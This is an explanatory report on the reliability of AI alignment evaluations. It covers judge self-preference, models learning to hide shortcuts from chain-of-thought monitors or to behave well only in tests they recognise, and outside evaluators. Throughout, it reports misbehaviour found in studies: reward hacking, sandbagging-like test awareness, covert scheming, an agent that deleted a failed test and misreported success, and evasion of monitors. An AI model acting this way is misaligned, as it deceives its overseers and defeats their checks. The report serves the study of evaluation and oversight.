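One way to test a judge for self-preference is to look only at questions it answered incorrectly, because it then has no good reason to prefer its own answer. However, a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it would sometimes vote for its own wrong answer just by guessing.

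Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this with a substitution. The judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one, and the researchers record the probability *s* that it votes for its own. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and ask again. Self-preference is the average difference:

$$\Delta=s(\text{own wrong answer})-s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

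For tasks without a correct answer, such as summaries, "wrong" means that other AI models rated the answer worse than the competing one. The table shows four of the results, with the middle column calculated from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
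| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The smaller Llama model was about as likely to vote for any wrong answer as for its own, but the larger one favoured its own wrong answers. Strong models make few mistakes, so some of these results rest on little data. The Qwen figure comes from only 20 questions.

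Roytburg and colleagues repeated experiments from four earlier papers and concluded that judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the preference became negative for both GPT models tested. That reversal calls for some caution, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 was too lenient towards older GPT models, it would have labelled only their very bad summaries as worse, and GPT-4's votes against those summaries would have been justified.

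The correction also explains a disagreement about model size. *Beyond the Surface* found that the smallest Qwen judge was by far the most biased, overrating its own answers by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a model 28 times larger. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data, the small model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers equally often. Its votes were nearly random, which looks like strong self-preference when a model's own answers are rarely the better ones. The larger model voted for its own inferior answers 9.2 points more often than for other models', so it was the one that favoured itself.

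A judge that guesses will still pass many dishonest successors, whichever company built them, if it accepts a third of all wrong answers. With the correction, developers can tell whether a judge is uncertain and needs more ability or information, or really prefers its own answers and should not score them.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the judge

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference in *Who Judges Matters*. Judges from four open model families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and every judge was given every pair in both orders. The answers from a judge's own family always came from a different model than the judge.

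The obvious calculation is to ask how much more often a judge supports its own family than other families. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its relatives by 16.0 points and the Yi judge by −0.4. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's the weakest, so the calculation mostly measured quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. If *P(j, f)* is the share of comparisons that judge *j* awards to family *f*, counting a tie as half, the family's lift is

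$$\text{lift}_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

Good answers now raise both terms, so their quality cancels out.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The researchers calculated the lifts before rounding, and all four were statistically significant. As a check that didn't depend on AI judges, two people compared a sample of the answers without knowing their source. The family effect stayed almost the same when the researchers took these verdicts into account.

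These results conflict less with those of Roytburg and colleagues than they appear to from the headline figures. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and 89.6% of that is due to uncertainty, about 4 points remain, which is within the range that Awuni and colleagues found. The two studies also measure different things. Substituting another model's wrong answer removes any bonus that the judge gives to both answers, so it can hide family preference if the other model belongs to the judge's family.

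Other studies found the preference in some families but not others. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people score 5,364 answers from nine models, then estimated how much higher each judge scored its own answers and its family's than the human scores predicted. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favoured their families, but Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The effects were small, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only 0.02, about the size of the bias itself. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference in any of three families, including Llama and Qwen. Developers therefore have to measure the preference for their own judge on their own kind of test.

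### Why hiding the author's name doesn't help

AI judges can favour their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote each one. Ansari and colleagues tested this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

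The researchers then repeated 200 of the questions with the names visible, and the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

The bias can also depend on whether the judge scores answers or ranks them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Developers who looked only at its scores would have thought it underrated its own answers.

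Judges that favour their own family without being told who wrote an answer may be responding to familiar writing. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each successive word fragment. Fragments written by a model from the judge's family were about twice as probable as others. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the effect of family on ratings shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes 61% of the preference, because something else could make the same text both more predictable and more highly rated. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

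*Beyond the Surface* comes closer to such an experiment. Another model rewrote both competing answers in the same style, and the apparent self-preference of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The paper's measure doesn't separate preference from guessing, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 7.2 points is bias.

### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour a model from another company if the two think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured similarity by how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what chance would produce. A simpler measure on which they built is

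$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 82%. If the observed share is 91%, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure also depends on which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

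Nine judges then marked other models' written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects ability, since good judges resemble other good models. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

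Whether this counts as favouritism hardly matters for an alignment test, because a judge that shares a successor's false beliefs will miss them either way. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, choosing a judge from another company gives less protection than it used to.

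### Do judges excuse unsafe behaviour?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answer quality, such as which summary is better or which medical answer is more useful. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately left out potentially harmful prompts. A judge of alignment more often has to decide whether an action was dangerous or dishonest, and there is little direct evidence on whether judges favour their own model family in those decisions.

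The best evidence concerns models reviewing their own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding confidential emails. They presented the same action either in a new conversation, for the model to assess, or as the model's own earlier turn, followed by a request to rate it.

Models often rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code they had written after following hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were much rarer.

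Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect if the code appeared in a new conversation. The bias came from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model really had produced the action. In the code experiments, it was much weaker for actions produced by other models. Developers can therefore avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. In a new conversation, the model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated its code in the same response that produced it. A test using other models' code would have missed this drop, so developers should also test a judge on actions it has just taken.

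Khullar and colleagues point out that this leniency looks like collusion but occurred in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. Their experiment shows how the presentation changes a verdict, but not whether a judge in a new conversation is too lenient towards a model from its own family.

*MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of AI counsellors, looked for such leniency and found no sign that two judges from different companies favoured models from their own families when deciding whether a reply was harmful. But the judges agreed at close to chance level on most of the counsellors, so their verdicts may have been too noisy to reveal a preference.

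It is still unclear whether judges are more lenient towards unsafe actions by models from their own family. Developers could test this with model organisms, by training the same dishonest behaviour into a model from the judge's family and into an unrelated model, then comparing how often the judge misses it in each.

### What each choice of judge leaves uncorrected

Developers can choose a judge from another family, which removes self-preference and family preference but not the judge's preference for models that resemble it in other ways. The outside judge may also be less capable. Outside judges are useful for checking an improvement that a related judge has reported. Suppose a successor's score rises from 60 to 80 with the family's own judge, but from 55 to 65 with unrelated judges. Half of the 20-point improvement then depends on the choice of judge. The family judge may have noticed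 a real improvement that the others missed, so people should read the answers on which the judges disagree.

A mixed panel reduces the effect of one judge's bias but doesn't remove it. If one judge in four adds 8 points to the score of a model from its own family, the panel's average is still 2 points too high. This can matter in close comparisons. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge in the panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had more success with a panel that weighted selected judges to match human ratings. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, all 12 of their judges of image captions favoured their own captions, and the weighted panel reduced this bias.

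Panels also contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Kohli (2026) applied this formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to nine judges from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best member alone on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

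Using judges from different model families helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family count as 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as 1.5. The study's panel still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel can be worth having even when most of its members are redundant.

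Developers can ask people to score a sample of the answers, then use those scores to estimate how many points the judge adds for models from its own family. They can then subtract that amount from its other scores for those models, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. The correction may stop working if the successor's answers differ from those in the sample. Human scores are also noisy. For *CAREBench*, a test of how models respond to prompts involving risks to children, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked parents whether the models' answers were acceptable. When a second parent independently judged the answers to 30 of the prompts, the verdicts agreed 78% of the time. People are also biased, for example towards answers that agree with them, and this preference produced sycophantic models. Because the correction relies on human scores, it doesn't remove errors that the judge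 and the people share.

Rule-based scoring doesn't need an AI judge. A program can check whether an answer matches the key, whether code passes its tests, or whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep. Such checks don't favour any model family, but they can't detect an answer that is literally true but misleading. An AI judge given a list of yes-or-no criteria can still favour its own family, because it decides whether each criterion is met. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted with such criteria.

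Changing or adding judges helps least when all the available judges share a blind spot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better with obvious harms such as violence. A successor that gives subtly harmful financial advice might therefore pass with a judge from any company. If the judges all passed it, comparing their verdicts would not reveal the problem. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and they were all wrong on about 29 of those. Kohli could identify these errors only because 100 people had labelled each question.

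## Checking whether the training changed what the tests can detect

Even a fair judge can score only what the successor writes and does during a test. Training can change that behaviour without removing the fault, as the confession training in AuditBench did. The successor may stop showing the signs that a test is meant to detect, or it may learn to recognise tests and behave well during them.

Suppose developers look for lies by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Before training, the model lies in 200 of 1,000 tasks, and its reasoning reveals 180 of those lies. After training, the developers find only 40. If the reasoning still reveals nine lies in ten, the model now lies in about 44 tasks and the method has worked well. But the model may still lie in 200 tasks, with reasoning that now reveals one lie in five. The developers see 40 lies in both cases because,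 leaving false alarms aside,

$$\text{measured rate}=\text{actual rate}\times\text{sensitivity}$$

The testers may have measured the test's sensitivity with planted faults, but that measurement no longer applies if the training changed how openly the model reasons.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

When a model takes a shortcut in training, such as writing code that passes the grader's tests without solving the task, the plan often appears in its written reasoning, so developers use AI monitors to read that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

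| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of the problem, but the solutions suggested the opposite.

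The first measure was misleading even about the shortcuts the model still mentioned. Suppose the 26% was a rise in shortcuts, say from 1,000 to 1,260. The number the model left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by 10%, from 888 to about 801. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model using fewer telltale words when it did mention a shortcut.

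In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in shortcuts, since models can learn more shortcuts during any long training run.

OpenAI had deliberately studied the same risk in March 2025, in *CoT Monitoring* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for a model's written reasoning). A monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch shortcuts far more effectively than one that saw only its actions and outputs. OpenAI then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A small amount of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while still taking shortcuts. A good result from a short trial therefore doesn't show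 that more of the same training would be safe.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accidental run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This policy removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but it can still become less useful to monitors for other reasons. In the *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic reported slightly more illegible and unfaithful reasoning than in Claude Opus 5, though less than in two other recent models. The new model was also better than most earlier Claude models at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it is harder to monitor. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute says that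 several of the properties monitors depend on are weakening.

### Good behaviour in recognised tests

A model can also score better because it recognises more tests. Suppose it misbehaves in 12% of scenarios that it takes to be real and in 2% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 20% of the scenarios, its overall rate is

$$0.2\times 2\%+0.8\times 12\%=10\%$$

If training raises the share of tests the model recognizes to 80% and changes nothing else, its overall rate of misbehavior in the tests falls to 4%. The model still misbehaves 12% of the time in real use, where nothing suggests a test.

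OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles before acting. These principles opposed covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. Across 26 test settings unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

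After training, the models' reasoning also contained more statements that they might be in a test. To find out whether this affected their behavior, Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning and let the model continue from there. Covert actions became less common when the edited reasoning included awareness of a test, and more common when it included the opposite. They concluded that recognizing tests might account for part of the improvement.

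Recognition probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%. If training had not changed how o3 behaved in either the tests it recognised or the tests it didn't, its rate in unrecognised tests would have been at least 13% both before and after training. To reach an overall rate of 0.4%, it would then have had to recognise about 97% of the tests. The method probably did change the model's behaviour, but the drop may overstate how much.

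### How often recent models recognise tests

Developers can count how often a model remarks that it may be in a test, but the count also depends on how the model talks. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, in its notes on Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, and less to a change in how it reasoned about tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The companion *Overview* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts.

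To check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so, Anthropic gives an AI investigator tools for interpreting the model's internal activity. One tool translates the activity at a particular word into an English description. A judge then rates the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that recognition appears to have shaped a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) collects the results for four models.

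| Model | Audit transcripts in which recognition appeared to shape a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | 43% |

As cheema objects, these figures don't show how recognising a test changed the behaviour, or by how much. Recognition doesn't always improve behaviour. Anthropic's September system card describes cases where Mythos 5.1 internally treated a situation as fake. In some it behaved well, and in others it complied with a harmful request or took an unauthorised action. A model that treats a situation as fake may be less careful, so recognition can also make it behave worse in a test than it ordinarily would.

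In one simulated conversation, a user came to depend heavily on Mythos 5.1 over many months, and the model kept directing the user to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, yet a translation of the model's internal activity included the phrase "reward-model scoring example". But a model produced that translation, and Anthropic took this and similar cases from transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The cases show that a model can recognize that it is being evaluated without saying so, but they don't establish how often this happens.

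### Varying the recognition

Comparing a model's behaviour on tests it recognises as tests with its behaviour on those it doesn't can mislead, because the recognised tests may also be the most extreme or artificial. Researchers get better evidence by keeping the scenario fixed and changing whether the model recognises it as a test, as Schoen and colleagues did using the model's written reasoning.

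Testers can also find a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with recognising a test, subtract it while the model works, and measure the behaviour again. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes experiments in which Anthropic tried this in 2025. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, a later review, the model misbehaved in 0% of the tests normally and in 8% with the pattern suppressed, so its perfect score had depended partly on recognising the tests.

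*Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing Mythos Preview's recognition that it is being tested made it more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effect on deception or seeking power. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Another is that the suppressed pattern also carries a general suspicion that something is wrong, so suppressing it made the model too trusting of users with bad intentions. To partly separate these explanations, researchers can subtract unrelated patterns of the same strength to see how much damage any such intervention does, and check whether the model still notices an obviously suspicious request.

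The easiest experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) added one sentence to a scenario that tempts agents to cheat, telling them it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

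A developer who tested both versions only with that sentence would have seen cheating fall from 53% to 7%. Without the sentence, cheating fell from 57% to 34%, a drop about half as large. On a wider set of scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had exploitable flaws, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. The experiment took a couple of days and its main result comes from a single scenario, so peralice calls the findings very tentative. Repeating it across hundreds of scenarios would cost developers little compared with training a model.

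### Measuring a test's conditions before and after training

Developers can check for both problems by measuring the conditions a test depends on as well as its score. They run the same scenarios on the model before and after training and compare at least three things.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of tests | Remarks about tests, and signs of recognition in internal activity | A rise |
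| Openness of reasoning | The share of shortcuts or lies, identified in some other way, that the reasoning mentions | A fall |
| Willingness to take part | The share of harmless requests that the model refuses | A rise |

Refusals matter because a model that refuses a task has no chance to lie in it. Suppose a model lies in 25 of 500 scenarios before training. After training, it refuses 300 of them and lies in 10 of the other 200. The reported rate of lying falls from 5% to 2%, but the rate among the scenarios it didn't refuse is still 5%.

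Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* made a comparison of this kind, measuring misalignment, recognition of tests, excessive refusal and shortcut-taking at different stages of training. Most of these properties seemed to come from the initial training on text and from imitating example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), with little contribution from later reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that the finding may not hold for other models.

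Developers can also track a condition throughout training. In its September system card, Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader that the task hadn't mentioned. The model did so in most of the long programming tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate changed little during training. In tasks meant to train alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end of training. A steady rate suggests that this stage of training did not teach the model to think about graders, though the measure covers only what the model wrote.

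Recognition may rise because any further training makes the model more capable, so developers should also train a control copy for the same time without the proposed method. If recognition rises from 20% to 30% in the control and to 60% in the successor, most of the increase comes from the method. Developers also need enough transcripts, since a rise from 10 remarks to 14 in 200 transcripts could easily be chance.

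If the method has clearly changed one of these conditions, developers can reject it, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026 with methods that made models recognize tests more often. A less drastic response is to discount the score. Developers can recalculate it on the scenarios where the model took part and showed no sign of recognizing the test, or repeat the test with recognition suppressed, and count only the improvement that remains. Rejection makes more sense when the proposer has other methods with similar scores.

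A rejection rule also creates a selection effect. If the proposer offers 150 methods and developers discard those whose successors often remark on tests, the remaining methods will include some whose successors rarely recognise tests and others whose successors recognise them without saying so. Developers should therefore select methods without using one of the measures of recognition, such as the internal one, and apply that measure only to the final candidate.

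Some tests are developed only after a model has been released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, nobody knew how well it could control its written reasoning, because the benchmark for this did not yet exist. Developers who keep a copy of the model from before the alignment training can run a new test on it later to get the missing "before" measurement.

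### Evidence that the method could not have changed

Google discovered the unmentioned shortcuts because it could look for them in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. Every proposed method needs a second source of evidence, like the solutions. The training is supposed to change the successor's behaviour, but it must not be able to change how reliably this source records that behaviour. For example, a system log records that a file was deleted, whatever the model writes about it.

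In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2's descriptions made some of its solutions look so honest that the grader seemed to have flagged them by mistake, but the code used different numbers from those in the descriptions. Someone who compares the description with the code can catch this mismatch however persuasive the description is.

Real use is another source of evidence, and because it isn't a test, a model can't recognize it as one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents for programming. About 2% contained a severe case of misreported success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. A monitor could have caught this from the agent's reasoning, which mentioned the deletion, but the missing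 test would have been visible in the files even if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

Developers can collect such evidence before a public release by letting their own staff use the model. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1, its monitors detected the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure includes only what the monitors could recognise, and office work gives the model few of the high-stakes opportunities to misbehave that developers worry about most.

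Internal activity is a weaker second source of evidence than it may seem. A training method that never uses internal measurements doesn't directly train the model to evade them, but it still changes the model's internal workings, so a detector built for the old model may fail on the new one. Developers should rebuild or recheck the detector after training.

### When no independent source is left

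For some faults, the developers may find that the training has changed every source of evidence. Suppose the successor now recognises nearly all tests, its reasoning no longer mentions why it acts as it does, and nobody can check the outcomes that matter. If 99% of honest successors and 95% of dishonest ones would then pass, a pass raises the probability that the successor is honest from 50% to only 51%.

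The best remedy is to go back to the model from before the training and find out which part of the method changed what the tests can detect. If the grader could see the written reasoning, the developers can hide the reasoning from it and train again. If the training examples resembled the tests, they can use less similar ones, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their ethical advice examples. The new successor may score lower, but its score will be better evidence of whether it is aligned.

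Some researchers would prefer to make test recognition harmless. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, says the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The argument for this aim is strong. More capable models will probably recognise more tests whatever their developers do, so rejecting every model that recognises tests would eventually mean rejecting all models. An honest successor may recognise a test and tell the truth anyway. But to confirm that recognition makes no difference, developers must observe the model when it doesn't suspect a test, and those occasions become rarer as recognition improves. Developers can create substitutes for them by suppressing recognition, as long as the suppression works.

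If none of this restores an independent source, developers can still use the successor for work whose results they can check, such as programs with thorough tests, and keep it away from decisions where an undetected lie could do serious harm. They should also stop training it against the compromised tests, because further training could hide the fault more thoroughly and they would have no way to tell.

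## Using evaluators outside the developer

Developers who no longer trust their own tests can ask another company, a government institute or a non-profit to test the successor. This helps only if the outsiders could notice a fault the developers would miss, or would report one the developers would rather keep quiet. If an outside firm asks the same 500 honesty questions and uses the same judge, it will overlook the same lies and get nearly the same score. It can still confirm that the developers reported their result correctly.

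### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in at least four respects, and each protects against a different error.

| Independence of | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The developer neither pays the evaluator nor decides what it publishes | The evaluator plays down a bad result |
| Judge | The models that score the answers come from another family | The judge overrates answers that resemble its own |
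| Method | The evaluator uses another kind of evidence, such as internal activity or records of real use | A successor that behaves well only in tests passes again |
| Information | The evaluator decides what to examine | The developer leaves out the evidence that matters, on purpose or by accident |

Suppose a university team tests the successor with its own money and may publish whatever it finds. It uses a public list of honesty questions and a judge from the successor's model family. The team has no stake in a good result, but it could still miss every lie that the judge marks as true. The developer's staff use a simple program to compare the successor's reports of its work with the system logs. They would like the successor to pass, but their check could catch a false report that the university's judge would accept.

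### Rival companies testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. It also found some sycophancy in every model it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3. OpenAI found that Claude models invented few answers in its tests for invented facts, but refused up to 70% of the questions.

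In such an exercise, each company can find faults that the other does not test for. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, whereas Anthropic had tests for it. A rival also has little reason to be lenient. However, Claude models ran and scored many of Anthropic's tests, so any preference for other Claude models could have affected the comparison. Neither company could examine the internal activity of the other's models.

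### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not alignment. It still shows in unusual detail what an outside evaluator may see and what it may publish.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR never tried Anthropic's unreleased models itself and did not ask to.

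Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two seemed plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

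METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

METR found that the public wording was more reassuring than the private evidence. The finding didn't depend on information Anthropic lacked, since the company already had the figure of 1.97 or could easily have calculated it. METR did need access to the private report and no stake in how the public version sounded.

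METR's measure of progress was less independent, because it used Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index designed by the research group Epoch AI. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. An evaluator with a separate measure of progress might have been able to tell which explanation was right.

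Outsiders can also find weaknesses in an argument without seeing much secret information. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

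The outside review closest to alignment had much less evidence to work from. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence presented, but not that the company left out or never found a worrying transcript.

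Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may have improved the argument, but it can't replace an outside review because Claude is the model family being assessed.

### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

The terms of the November assessment let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

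Anthropic explained that the details could help other AI developers move faster. When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report. In a letter of December 4, White (2026) called the information highly commercially sensitive and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

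The argument is serious even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because if other companies learned how to speed up their research, everyone would have less time to solve alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), who expects AI to go very badly at the current pace, accepted the redactions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as a condition of having the assessment at all, but he also wants the US Congress to see the full version. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

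Anthropic's reason is a weaker argument against showing the evidence to a second evaluator in confidence. That evaluator could say whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing anything that would help a competitor. The main drawback is the greater chance of a leak. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

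Developers may find it easier to be open about an honesty method, because they can let outsiders read the successor's answers while keeping the training recipe secret. Transcripts of a model lying seldom contain information about how to build a more capable one.

### Faults that outsiders found

Some of the best results come from outsiders who try to defeat a developer's safeguards. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

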